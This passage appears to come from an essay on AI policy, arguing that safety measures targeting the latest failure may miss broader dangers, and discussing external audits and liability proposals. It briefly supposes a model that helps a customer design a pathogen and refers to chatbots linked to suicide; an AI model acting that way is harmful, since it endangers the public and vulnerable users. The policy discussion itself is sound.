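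Airport shoe inspections have the same weakness, because they guard against the hiding place the last attacker used. A targeted measure is a better use of resources than a general one only if the path it blocks accounts for a large enough share of the total danger. The path behind the most recent failure is well known, but it doesn't necessarily account for that much.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that narrow harms will lead to broader protection. They think anger about chatbots and suicide could produce compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public but change nothing else.

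The same could happen with the incidents of 2026. The external auditors in the White House accord could look for failures that nobody has seen yet, if companies give them enough access and time. But an auditor who checks only that test systems are sealed off could approve a company whose model helps a customer design a pathogen.
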